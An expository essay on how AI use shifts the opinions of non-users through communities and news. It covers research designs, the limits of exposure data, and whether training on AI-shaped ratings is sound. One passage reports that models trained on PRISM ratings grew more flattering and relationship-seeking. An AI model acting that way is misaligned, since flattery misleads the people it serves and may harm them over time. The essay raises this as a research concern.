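Community-level exposure is the same value for everyone in a community, such as the share of a town's residents who use AI. Researchers using this measure don't need to know who talks to whom. They only have to assume that people don't influence anyone outside their own community, which statisticians call *partial interference*. If that holds, comparing towns captures what a resident hears from her hairdresser as well as from the five contacts she would name in a survey.

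Hardly any community is that isolated, so it makes sense to choose one whose borders conversation and reading seldom cross.

| Community | Possible exposure value | How outside influence gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Town or county | Share of residents who use AI | Commuting, national media |
| Workplace | Share of employees who use AI | Family, friends, clients |
| School | Share of pupils who use AI | Social media, other schools |
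| Language group | Share of AI text in its newspapers | Bilingual readers |
| A newspaper's audience | Share of AI text in that paper | Other papers and their readers |
| Week, month or year | AI use or AI text in the whole country | Lasting effects of earlier periods |

For workplaces, company records like Microsoft's are the best source, but they cover one firm at a time. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) uses a national survey of businesses, in which 78% to 86% of firms in the largest metropolitan areas reported no AI use. Those figures are now old, and they count firms instead of people, so an employer may answer "no" even if half the staff use ChatGPT on their own.

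Parikh and colleagues cite a finding that two-thirds of US teenagers have used chatbots. Comparing schools requires a figure for each one, though, so a researcher would have to survey the pupils.

Exposure is easier to compare between periods of time. Anthropic now samples conversations with its Claude chatbot continuously and can track their subjects by day and hour (Anthropic, 2026). On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

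### AI use by country, state and county

Microsoft publishes the most detailed figures on AI use by place. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) measures use as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the reporting period. The country figures below come from Heute's *KI-Boom hält an, Österreich liegt weit über dem Schnitt* and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The county figures come from *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

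| Place | Quarter of 2026 | Share who used AI |
|---|---|---|
| World | Second | 18.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | Second | 73.3% |
| Singapore | Second | 64.3% |
| France | Second | 49.6% |
| United States | Second | 33.0% |
| US metropolitan counties | First | 32.9% |
| US counties with smaller towns | First | 21.8% |
| US rural counties | First | 16.2% |

Maryland had the highest AI adoption of any US state at 36.3%, followed by Utah and Texas, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). State averages hide larger differences within states. Axios (2026) reports 28.4% for Minnesota's metropolitan counties and 13.1% for its rural ones, a gap three times as large as the one between Maryland and the whole country. A county is therefore usually a better unit than a state for measuring exposure.

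Microsoft estimates these shares from data its software collects. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* notes that the data come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products, only partly capture Apple devices, and are patchy for Russia, Iran and China. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* points out that someone who opened a chatbot once counts as much as someone who uses it every day.

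The figures also look too low. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49% of US adults and roughly 56% of those under 65 said they use chatbots. Microsoft's estimate for the same quarter was 31.3%. Part of the gap may come from people who told Pew they use chatbots but hadn't used one recently or didn't use them on a computer.

Undercounting AI use distorts estimates of spillover even if Microsoft ranks places correctly. If true use is 1.8 times Microsoft's figure everywhere, the gap in use between metropolitan and rural counties is 30 percentage points instead of 17. If non-users' opinions differed by 3 points between the two groups of counties, the spillover would be 10 points for a rise in use from 0 to 100 percent, but a researcher using Microsoft's figures would report 18.

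Anthropic's index measures how much Claude is used in a place relative to its working-age population. A value of 1 means average use. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives the District of Columbia 3.82, the highest value in the US. Some of that use may come from commuters who use Claude at work in Washington but live in Maryland or Virginia.

On Anthropic's index of Claude use, Singapore scored 4.6 and Nigeria 0.2 in the figures published in 2025. The blog post *Claude AI Usage by Country* (2026) reports that Israel led the January 2026 edition with 4.90 and the US scored 3.69. The US ranks near the top for Claude use but only 21st in Microsoft's ranking by share of people who use any AI tool. Heavy use raises a country's score on Anthropic's index but doesn't affect Microsoft's share.

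Both companies' country totals need to be divided by population to measure exposure. India accounted for 5.8% of worldwide Claude use in November 2025, second only to the US, and Anthropic attributes this to the size of India's population.

### AI text in local news

For a newspaper's audience, the exposure value can be the share of its articles that contain AI text. Russell and colleagues audited American newspapers from summer 2025 and found that this share varied widely by state, owner and language. The AI detector flagged 16.5% of articles in Maryland, 13.9% in Alabama and 13.6% in Tennessee, but 3.4% in Massachusetts and 2.9% in New Hampshire. The rate was above 15% at Boone News Media and CherryRoad Media, and below 1% at the Hearst Corporation. It was 8.0% for articles in English and about four times that for articles in other languages.

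Maryland has the highest figure on both measures, but AI use and AI text don't always rise together. Rural counties have fewer AI users, while small papers publish more AI text than large ones. Suppose non-users' opinions shift by 1 point for every 10% of residents who use AI and by 2 points for every 10% of the local paper's articles that contain AI text. In a city where 33% of people use AI and 2% of articles contain AI text, non-users shift by 3.3 + 0.4 = 3.7 points. In a rural county where the figures are 16% and 9%, they shift by 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4 points. A researcher who looked only at AI use would see a difference of 0.3 points and estimate the effect of local use at about 0.2 points per 10% of residents instead of 1.

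### Why a person's own use is left out

In a small community, one person's AI use changes the average. In an office of five people where three use AI, the average is 60%. But three of a non-user's four colleagues use AI (75%), compared with two of a user's four (50%).

Researchers leave out the person's own use because its direct effect could otherwise be mistaken for a spillover. Suppose 60% of people in an office use AI, it shifts each user's opinion by 4 points, and colleagues never influence one another. Average opinion in the office then shifts by 2.4 points, while opinion in an office without AI doesn't shift. Dividing 2.4 by 60% gives 4 points, which a careless researcher might attribute to colleagues. If she compares only the non-users in the two offices, she correctly finds no difference.

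The correction automatically gives non-users a higher exposure than users in the same office, 75% against 50%, so it is safest to compare non-users with other non-users. In a county of 50,000 people, this doesn't matter because one person hardly changes the share.

### Two-stage trials

Researchers can also create differences between communities by experiment. In the first stage of a *two-stage trial*, they randomly assign communities to a high or a low level of AI use. In the second, they randomly choose which people in each community get AI. With the formula from the levy example (4 × own use + 10 × share of AI users), towns at 80% and 20% would come out like this:

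| | 80% use AI | 20% use AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' shift | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-users' shift | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Average shift | 11.2 | 2.8 | 8.4 |

Non-users in the two towns differ by 6 points, which is 10 × (0.80 − 0.20). That difference is the spillover effect, since neither group uses AI. The 4-point gap between users and non-users within each town is the direct effect. The 8.4-point difference between the town averages is the overall effect of raising AI use from 20% to 80%.

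An ordinary cluster trial would give AI to everyone in some towns and nobody in others. It would measure the total effect of 14 points, but the towns with AI would have no non-users to study. Felton suggests that cluster trials could be invaluable for learning the effects of widespread access to generative AI.

A real trial would be messier, since researchers can offer people AI but can't make them use it. If nobody used it before and half of those who get an offer accept, 40% of people would use AI in the towns with more offers and 10% in the towns with fewer. Non-users in the two groups of towns would then differ by 3 points instead of 6. Non-users would also include the people who declined, and the towns with more offers would have more of them. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers could recruit a group of non-users in every town beforehand, offer them nothing, and measure only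 that group's opinions.

Such trials are expensive because precision depends mostly on the number of towns. Suppose a trial interviews 200 non-users in each of 20 towns, opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 2% of the variation in opinion lies between towns. The margin of error for the difference between high-use and low-use towns is then about 2.8 points. Interviewing every non-user in every town would lower it only to about 2.5, while doubling the number of towns would lower it to 2.0. Schools and offices are easier than towns to recruit in large numbers.

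### Randomizing the news for a whole country

News can reach everyone in a country, so there may be no separate communities to compare. In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) compared weeks instead of communities. Their experiment didn't involve AI, but its design could help researchers study AI-written news.

The researchers spent three years winning the trust of American news outlets, including The Nation and Ms. Magazine. For each experiment, a group of two to five outlets agreed on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, and each wrote roughly one article on it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major events on that subject, and flipped a coin to decide which week the articles would come out. In the other week, the outlets tried not to publish more than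 usual on the subject.

Each experiment could affect millions of people but counted as a single observation. King and colleagues ran 35 of them between October 2014 and March 2016, stopping when the main results were statistically significant. They chose a week because they had evidence that effects fade quickly. Page views of the articles fell by 95.7% between the first day and the sixth.

The outlets published 10.7 articles on the policy area in an average treatment week and 7.7 in an average control week. The three extra articles led to about 13,166 extra Twitter posts on the policy area over the week, which is 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or about 10% of the volume over six days. The estimate is imprecise, with a rough confidence interval from about zero to twice the estimate.

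Among posts that took a side, the articles also raised the share that agreed with them by about 2.3 percentage points by the end of the week. The evidence for this is weaker, because the result was statistically significant only when the researchers combined five or six days. It also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because people who already agreed may have posted more.

An experiment on AI-written news would need articles on the same subject in both weeks, written by AI in one week and by people in the other. The effect would probably be much smaller, since King and colleagues compared publishing articles with not publishing them. Detecting a shift in opinion a tenth as large as theirs would take about 3,500 experiments, 100 times as many as they ran. The comparison would also miss any influence that builds up over months, because a coin flip sets the order of the weeks, and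 the control week would often follow the treatment week and share the accumulated effect.

Researchers could avoid both problems by studying local papers. A newspaper chain planning to introduce AI writing could do so one paper at a time, in random order, while researchers survey readers in every town for a year. Many papers could take part at once, and few people read another town's local paper.

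### Launches, bans and outages

Companies and governments sometimes change AI exposure for a whole country at once, which creates a *natural experiment*. Parikh and colleagues suggest using new regulations and changes to a chatbot's safety filters in this way. The launch of AI search summaries is especially useful for studying non-users, because it changes what they read even if nobody around them starts using a chatbot.

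Google launched its AI summaries at different times in different countries, so a researcher could compare how opinions changed in countries with and without them. If support for water fluoridation fell by 5 points where Google had launched them and by 3 points where it hadn't yet, she would attribute 2 points of the drop to the launch. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that opinion would have changed equally in both places without the launch. Google chose which countries got the summaries first, so those countries may already have differed from the rest.

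Late launches are harder to study because few places remain without summaries. Suppose summaries shift opinion by one point a year for as long as people see them. Country A gets them in January 2024 and country B in January 2025. During 2025, opinion shifts by one point in both countries, so a researcher who uses A as the comparison for B will find no effect. She should compare B only with countries that still had no summaries in 2025.

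A chatbot launch can increase the number of AI users that people meet. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found sharp increases in AI use after major product launches, such as that of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025. If use jumped in one country but not in a similar one, researchers could compare how non-users' opinions changed in the two countries.

A chatbot ban could in principle isolate spillovers even better, because it takes the chatbot away from users without directly changing what non-users do. Any change among non-users must then come through other people or the media. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for most of April 2023, after the data protection regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. But people could get around the block with software that hides their location, and users still remembered what ChatGPT had told them, so a four-week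 ban may reveal little about opinions.

Outages are shorter still and are useful for studying outcomes that change within hours. If a popular chatbot fails on a Tuesday afternoon, a researcher could measure whether the share of AI text in that evening's local news falls. For Claude, the researcher could use Anthropic's hourly data to see when people stopped using it. Some users would switch to another chatbot, though, so an outage wouldn't stop all AI use.

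### Averages can't show who changed

A researcher who finds that opinion shifted more in high-use towns still doesn't know whether non-users shifted. Say opposition to the levy rose by 6 points more in a town where 40% use AI than in a town where nobody does. At least three explanations fit:

| Users' shift | Non-users' shift | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 |

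In the first row, AI hasn't influenced non-users. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called *ecological inference*, and it goes wrong because very different individual changes can produce the same average. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people whether they use AI and comparing only the non-users across towns.

Even then, non-users in different towns may not be alike. In a town where most people use AI, those who still don't may be unusually wary of it. If opposition to the levy averages 60 points among wary people and 50 among everyone else, non-users would average 55 in a high-use town where half of them are wary, and 52 in a low-use town where a fifth are. The towns would differ by 3 points even if AI had no influence on non-users. Surveying the same non-users before and after AI use rises would help, because researchers would know each person's starting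 opinion.

### How high-use places differ

Places with many AI users tend to be younger, richer and better educated. AI use averages 28.6% in US counties with more residents aged 18 to 24 and 20.3% in other counties, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. Anthropic's AI usage index is 1.8% higher for every 1% increase in economic output per person across states, although income explains less than half of the differences between them. Parikh and colleagues report that 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never use AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree.

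Counties also differ in the jobs people do. Misra and colleagues found more AI use in counties with many jobs in professional services, finance and health care, and less in counties with more farming, manufacturing and mining, even after adjusting for age, income and how urban the county is. Farmers may oppose a property tax because they own land, regardless of how their neighbours use ChatGPT.

Microsoft's county figures make it difficult to adjust for such differences, as researchers usually would. Many counties have too few computers in the data for a reliable figure, so Misra and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate AI use from neighbouring counties, the rest of the state, residents' ages and how urban the county is. The estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 residents, is based almost entirely on these other sources. A researcher who links opinions to estimated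 AI use in such places is therefore mostly linking them to age and rural life.

The problem remains in larger counties, even though they have more data of their own. When the team predicted each state's counties without any data on AI use from that state, the predictions correlated at 0.88 with the final estimates across 1,602 large counties. Demographic patterns, together with adjustments for computer and internet access, therefore account for about three-quarters of the variation (0.88² ≈ 0.77). A researcher who adjusts for these factors has about a quarter of the variation left, and some of that is noise. For a study of opinions, surveying AI use directly in a few dozen towns would probably be better than using estimates for 3,143 counties.

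### Influence across borders and across the country

People who live in one town and work in another bring arguments home. Suppose that, in the pair of towns at 80% and 20%, a quarter of everyone's contacts live in the other town. The true exposures are then 65% and 35%, and non-users differ by 3 points instead of 6. The researcher still divides by the official gap of 60 percentage points, so she estimates a spillover of 5 points instead of 10. Choosing towns far apart or using larger units, such as commuting areas, reduces this error, but fewer of the larger units are available.

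Choosing towns that are farther apart doesn't remove influence that reaches the entire country. In the two-stage trial above, all 10 points of the spillover came from AI use within the town. If only 4 of them come from local use and the other 6 come from national media and shared search summaries, non-users in the towns at 80% and 20% differ by 4 × 0.60 = 2.4 points, and dividing by 0.60 gives a spillover estimate of 4 points. The other 6 cancel out, as shared influence does when researchers compare people's contacts, and adding more towns wouldn't recover them.

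Finding no difference between places is weak evidence against nationwide influence. Comparing countries or language groups can reveal some of this influence, but several of the largest chatbots are the same almost everywhere.

### Before and after November 2022

When everyone in a country is exposed, researchers can only compare the present with the past. Repeated surveys from before ChatGPT's release show how opinions were already changing. If opposition to school levies rose from 40 to 46 points between 2016 and 2022, it would reach 50 in 2026 at the same rate. If the actual figure is 55, the extra 5 points include any national influence of AI that a comparison of towns would miss.

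National opinion figures also reflect everything else that changed. In 2022 many countries had their highest inflation in decades, the last pandemic restrictions were ending, and Twitter got a new owner a month before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was released on a specific date, but its use grew over years, so opinion would probably shift gradually, without a sudden jump that could be traced to AI. A whole country also provides only one series of figures, like a single experiment in the study by King and colleagues.

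Comparisons within the series can help. For "delve", researchers used a synthetic control made of other words to estimate how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT. For opinions, they could compare topics. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested made posts more favourable to some causes and less favourable to others. If AI is moving public opinion, people should have shifted towards the models' side more on topics where the models lean than on topics where they don't. Inflation might explain a change in views on taxes, but it is unlikely to explain that pattern across topics. But the models' lean may itself follow changes in public opinion, so researchers should measure it before they measure the opinions they want to explain.

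Researchers can't identify today's non-users in surveys from before 2022, because hardly anyone used a chatbot then. Comparing non-users in 2026 with all adults in 2021 would mix AI's influence with the effect of age, since non-users are older. Researchers need a survey that has followed the same people since before ChatGPT, so they can pick out those who never took up a chatbot and track how their opinions changed.

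### Choosing between community and contact measures

Measuring exposure for a whole community is useful when a decision affects everyone in it. A school board that wants to give every pupil a chatbot needs to know how it would affect whole schools, including pupils who don't use it. The board can learn this by comparing schools, without finding out which pupils are friends. The same applies to an editor who wants to know how AI-written articles affect a town, since readers repeat what they read to people who haven't read the articles.

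A contact measure suits questions about how influence spreads. The share of AI users in town is the same for the bookkeeper and her neighbour, so researchers can't use it to tell whether the bookkeeper's conversations with her daughter-in-law influence her more than the newspaper they both read. Contact measures also work better for people whose contacts live in many places, and for studies in a single town, where a community measure would give everyone the same value.

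If funding allows, a two-stage trial can record both how much a town uses AI and whether each non-user's contacts use it. If non-users in high-use towns shift even when none of their reported contacts use AI, influence is reaching them through routes that the contact survey missed. If they shift only when their own contacts use AI, conversation with those contacts is the more likely route.

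## Using non-users' judgments to train and evaluate AI

AI companies use people's opinions to build the next version of their models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare two answers from a chatbot and choose the better one. The company trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers also survey people about how AI should behave, and can test a chatbot by comparing its answers with the public's.

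*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a project that surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 about what they wanted from AI. The participants then wrote prompts and rated answers from up to four models at a time.

If AI has already shifted people's opinions, a company that trains a model on those opinions treats the shift as something people wanted. Suppose a town's average opposition to the school levy would be 50 points without AI, and AI has raised it to 56.84. If a company surveys the town and trains its next model to treat 56.84 as the middle of local opinion, it copies the old model's influence into the new one. Using non-users' judgments might seem to avoid this problem, because non-users have had less contact with AI.

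### Feedback between models and opinions

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how such a loop could make a false belief permanent. In its model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and an AI's answers, while the AI learns from their estimates. People don't realise that the AI's answers partly repeat their own estimates, so they count the same evidence twice.

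The outcome depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the other's belief) to 1 (considering it as reliable as one's own). Everyone ends up at the truth if the number of people, multiplied by the AI's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the AI, is 1 or less. If the product is higher, everyone ends up at a false value. With 100 people and trust of 0.1 in both directions, the product is exactly 1.

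Everyone in this model uses the AI, but the same mathematics can include non-users. If the AI learns only from 100 people who are not influenced by it, the feedback loop is broken. But if those people listen to friends who use the AI, its influence reaches them through those friends and returns to the AI. With trust of 0.1 at every step, a false belief can take hold again once each non-user listens to more than ten users.

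The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in a year of messages that people sent to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. It also turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, though not on every measure. The researchers aren't certain why. People may have started asking about different things, and a narrower range of subjects doesn't mean that anyone's opinion changed.

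### The case for including non-users

Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention to Non-Adopters* for consulting non-users because AI should work for them too. Developers mostly learn from chat logs and ratings, which come from people who already use AI. When the researchers recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies, fewer than 5% had never used a chatbot. In a national survey three months earlier, 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT.

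The researchers interviewed 23 "non-adopters", people who rarely or never used chatbots, and surveyed another 230 people, 136 of them non-adopters. Non-adopters were over four times as likely as regular users to name physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to name caring for others. Regular users gave more weight to writing and creative work. Interviewees described trouble typing, booking a dentist online and finding advice about pensions. Many wanted to learn to use a chatbot but had nobody to teach them.

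These are good reasons to include non-users, whether or not AI has influenced them. A retired teacher who can't find advice on her pension needs it just as much even if her view of the levy came from ChatGPT through her sister.

Zhou and colleagues don't claim that non-users provide an AI-free baseline, and that claim would need separate evidence. Their non-adopters include people who use a chatbot once every couple of months. The study also leaves out AI search summaries, so a person could read them every day and still count as a non-adopter.

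### Reweighting by AI use

Zhou and colleagues suggest giving non-adopters' ratings more weight. The usual formula is:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample

Suppose 5% of a company's raters are non-users, compared with 51% of adults. To match the adult population, the company can weight each non-user's rating by 0.51 / 0.05 = 10.2 and each user's rating by 0.49 / 0.95 = 0.52. A researcher who wants only non-users' opinions can set the users' weight to zero.

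In the invented town where users mostly know other users, AI has shifted users by 10 points and non-users by 3.8. If the raters resemble the town's users and non-users, the weights have these effects:

| Weight given to non-users as a group | AI's shift in the average |
|---|---|
| 5%, as among the raters | 9.69 |
| 51%, as in the population | 6.84 |
| 100% | 3.80 |

AI has shifted the town by 6.84 points. Counting only non-users removes 3.04 of those points, or 44%. The other 56% remains because AI has shifted non-users too.

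Counting only non-users can also increase the error. In the earlier example where people reacted against AI-written messages, AI moved non-users by −1.96 points but left the town's average unchanged. That average therefore had no error, and a researcher who dropped the users would introduce one of about two points.

Large weights also make an estimate less precise. If only 25 of 500 raters are non-users and each counts 20 times as much as a user, the whole sample is about as precise as 90 equally weighted raters. Gottfried and colleagues limited the most extreme weights in Pew's survey for this reason. Recruiting more non-users, as Zhou and colleagues did for their survey, would be better.

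### Whose values the weights change

Non-users differ from users in ways that have nothing to do with AI's influence. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots, compared with 66% of upper-income adults. Combining Pew's figures for each age group with rough population shares shows how much older non-users are:

| Age | Share of adults | Share of non-users |
|---|---|---|
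| 18–29 | 20% | 13% |
| 30–49 | 33% | 25% |
| 50–64 | 24% | 27% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% |

Suppose AI has influenced nobody, and opposition to the levy averages 60 points among people aged 65 and over and 50 among everyone else. The average is 52.3 for all adults but 53.5 for non-users, because a larger share of non-users are 65 or over. A researcher who counts only non-users might think she had removed AI's influence, when she had only given older people's views more weight.

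She can correct for this by weighting the non-users so that each age group has its normal share. Non-users under 30 would then each count as about one and a half people, and those 65 and over as about two-thirds of a person. She would need to do the same for income, education and anything else that affects both AI use and opinions.

Such corrections also go out of date. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, women were 30% less likely than men to be regular users. In Pew's later survey, almost as many women as men used chatbots, although men were still more likely to use them daily.

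Weighting non-users' judgments by age also can't correct for other differences between non-users and people their age. A 25-year-old may avoid chatbots because she distrusts technology companies, and that distrust could affect how she thinks a chatbot should behave.

The extra weight for older and poorer people is a mistake if the goal is to estimate what the public would think without AI, because it distorts the estimate. But a company that wants to serve people it has neglected may choose it deliberately.

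### Nobody has zero exposure

Researchers could also measure each non-user's indirect exposure to AI, for example as the share of that person's contacts who use it. They could then give more weight to the least exposed people, or estimate how opinion changes with exposure and extrapolate to zero exposure.

In the invented town, this would remove the remaining 3.8 points, because the formula is a straight line and AI reaches non-users only through the share of AI users around them. A researcher studying a real town wouldn't know whether either condition held.

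Suppose opposition averages 52 points among non-users when 20% of their contacts use AI and 56 points when 60% do, and nobody has a share below 20%. Extending a straight line through these averages to a share of zero gives an estimate of 50 for opposition without AI influence. But the figure might be 47 if the first few AI users a person meets have the most influence, or 52 if people ignore an argument until they hear it from several contacts. All three estimates fit the data equally well. If search summaries have also raised everyone's opposition by five points, all three are five points too high.

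Weighting can make a few people with low exposure to AI count for many, but it can't represent people with no exposure if there are none. A handful of people may avoid the internet, the news and everyone who uses AI, but they would be a poor guide to what others would think without AI, because they are also cut off from much else.

### Surveys from before 2022

Surveys from before ChatGPT's release avoid the problem of indirect exposure to chatbots, since hardly any chatbots existed then. Some also used large random samples. For example, a company could compare its model's answers about taxes with the public's answers in a 2021 survey.

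The main difficulty is that people's values also change for reasons other than AI. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research showing that values differ between generations and change as people age. A company that used 2021 opinions as its target would exclude AI's influence, but also everything people had learned since then from experience, news and each other.

Old opinions could also hold people back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values respond both to an AI assistant and to changing conditions around them. Without the parts for social influence and random change, their rule is:

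change in values = *α* × (AI's target − current values) + *w* × (values that suit current conditions − current values)

In the paper, the AI's target follows each user's past values, whereas a 2021 survey would be a fixed target. If *α* and *w* are equal, people's values would settle halfway between the 2021 survey and the values that suit current conditions. If conditions keep changing, people's values would change only half as fast as conditions do. This is a calculation from assumptions, and nobody has measured *α* for real chatbots. It does show that an old baseline is safer for checking a model than for training one, because checking doesn't pull people's values back towards 2021.

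Some preferences may change slowly enough for an old survey to remain useful. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of the PRISM participants about 22 months later, when 76% used AI more often. The researchers showed each participant the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. However, 47% made changes when invited to revise it. It's also easy to agree with a general statement one has written oneself. These participants had written theirs a year after ChatGPT came out.

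Old surveys also leave out much of what a company needs to know. Surveys from 2021 couldn't ask people to rate ChatGPT's answers because it hadn't been released, and general opinions are a poor substitute for such ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them with how they rated 29,347 answers. People who said they cared especially about an attribute, such as factual accuracy, preferred models that other participants saw as strong on it. But their priorities didn't predict how much they rewarded longer answers. So a company can't learn how long an answer should be from a survey in which people say they value accuracy.

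### When respondents share a source

A survey of 1,000 people is usually precise because their errors are largely unrelated and cancel out. An error here is the gap between a person's answer and what the researcher wants to know, such as what that person would think without AI. If many respondents got their arguments from the same chatbot, their errors point the same way and don't cancel out. When every pair of respondents has the same correlation *ρ* between their errors, the effective number of respondents is:

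effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 1,000 respondents and a correlation of 0.05 between their errors, the effective number of respondents is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 20. If the errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error rises from 1.2 points to 8.8. Surveying 100,000 people would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / 0.05 = 20.

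The 0.05 is invented, and the real correlation is unknown, but there are reasons to expect some. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most people who use chatbots rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to one of them could shift many people's beliefs at once. If respondents were split evenly between three chatbots with unrelated errors, the effective number would be about 57 instead of 20. But the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly leaned in the same directions, which would bring the effective number back down.

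Non-users' errors are probably less correlated, since fewer of their arguments come from AI. Even with a correlation of 0.01, though, 1,000 non-users would count as only 91 independent people. The survey results would not show this, because an ordinary margin of error, such as Pew's 1.6 points for 5,119 adults, reflects only chance variation in who was sampled, not influences that everybody shares.

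### Whether AI-shaped opinions should count for less

All of these corrections assume that an opinion is a worse guide for AI if AI helped to form it, but there is a serious case against this assumption. Newspapers, teachers and friends shape opinions too, and nobody removes their influence from survey results. Kanwal and Tran note that schools deliberately shape pupils' values, such as fairness and tolerance, and that health campaigns try to change what people want.

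The daughter-in-law asked ChatGPT about the levy, thought about its reasons and now holds them as her own. Giving her opinion less weight than the bookkeeper's would penalise her for looking something up. It could also restore mistakes that AI had corrected. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months, and an AI-free baseline would undo that reduction.

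Raters may not have an AI-free opinion to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially about unfamiliar moral questions. When the researchers excluded raters who often contradicted themselves, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A company may therefore gain more from checking whether its raters have settled views than from asking where those views came from.

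The best argument for discounting opinions that AI has shifted is that AI's influence, unlike a teacher's, is circular. A company that trains its model on opinions the model has shifted is using its own influence as evidence that the model is right. We would distrust a newspaper that campaigned against a levy for a year and then cited a poll of its readers as independent support. Training on ratings can also reward the wrong kind of influence. When Kirk and colleagues trained models on PRISM ratings, the models' responses became more flattering and more geared toward building a relationship with people. People liked this in short conversations, but it may be bad for them in the long run.

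Some researchers would judge a change of mind by how it came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes "legitimate" changes in moral preferences, which AI should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. AI has more reason to follow a view that someone reaches after considering many cases than one that changes because she stopped paying attention to the information in front of her. Kanwal and Tran similarly ask whether people endorse a change on reflection and whether it is free of manipulation.

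By that standard, reweighting by AI use is too crude, because it treats a user who was persuaded by good reasons the same as one who was misled. A company could instead show raters the strongest arguments on both sides before asking for their judgment, and give less weight to views that raters abandon after seeing them. This would work equally well for a non-user who heard a false claim from a friend.

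Whether the company should discount AI's influence also depends on what it wants to know. To find out whether its model has changed public opinion, it needs an estimate of what opinion would be without the model, and non-users and old surveys can each provide part of that estimate. To decide how a chatbot should answer the bookkeeper's questions about her tablets, it needs to know what she wants now, regardless of who or what influenced her.
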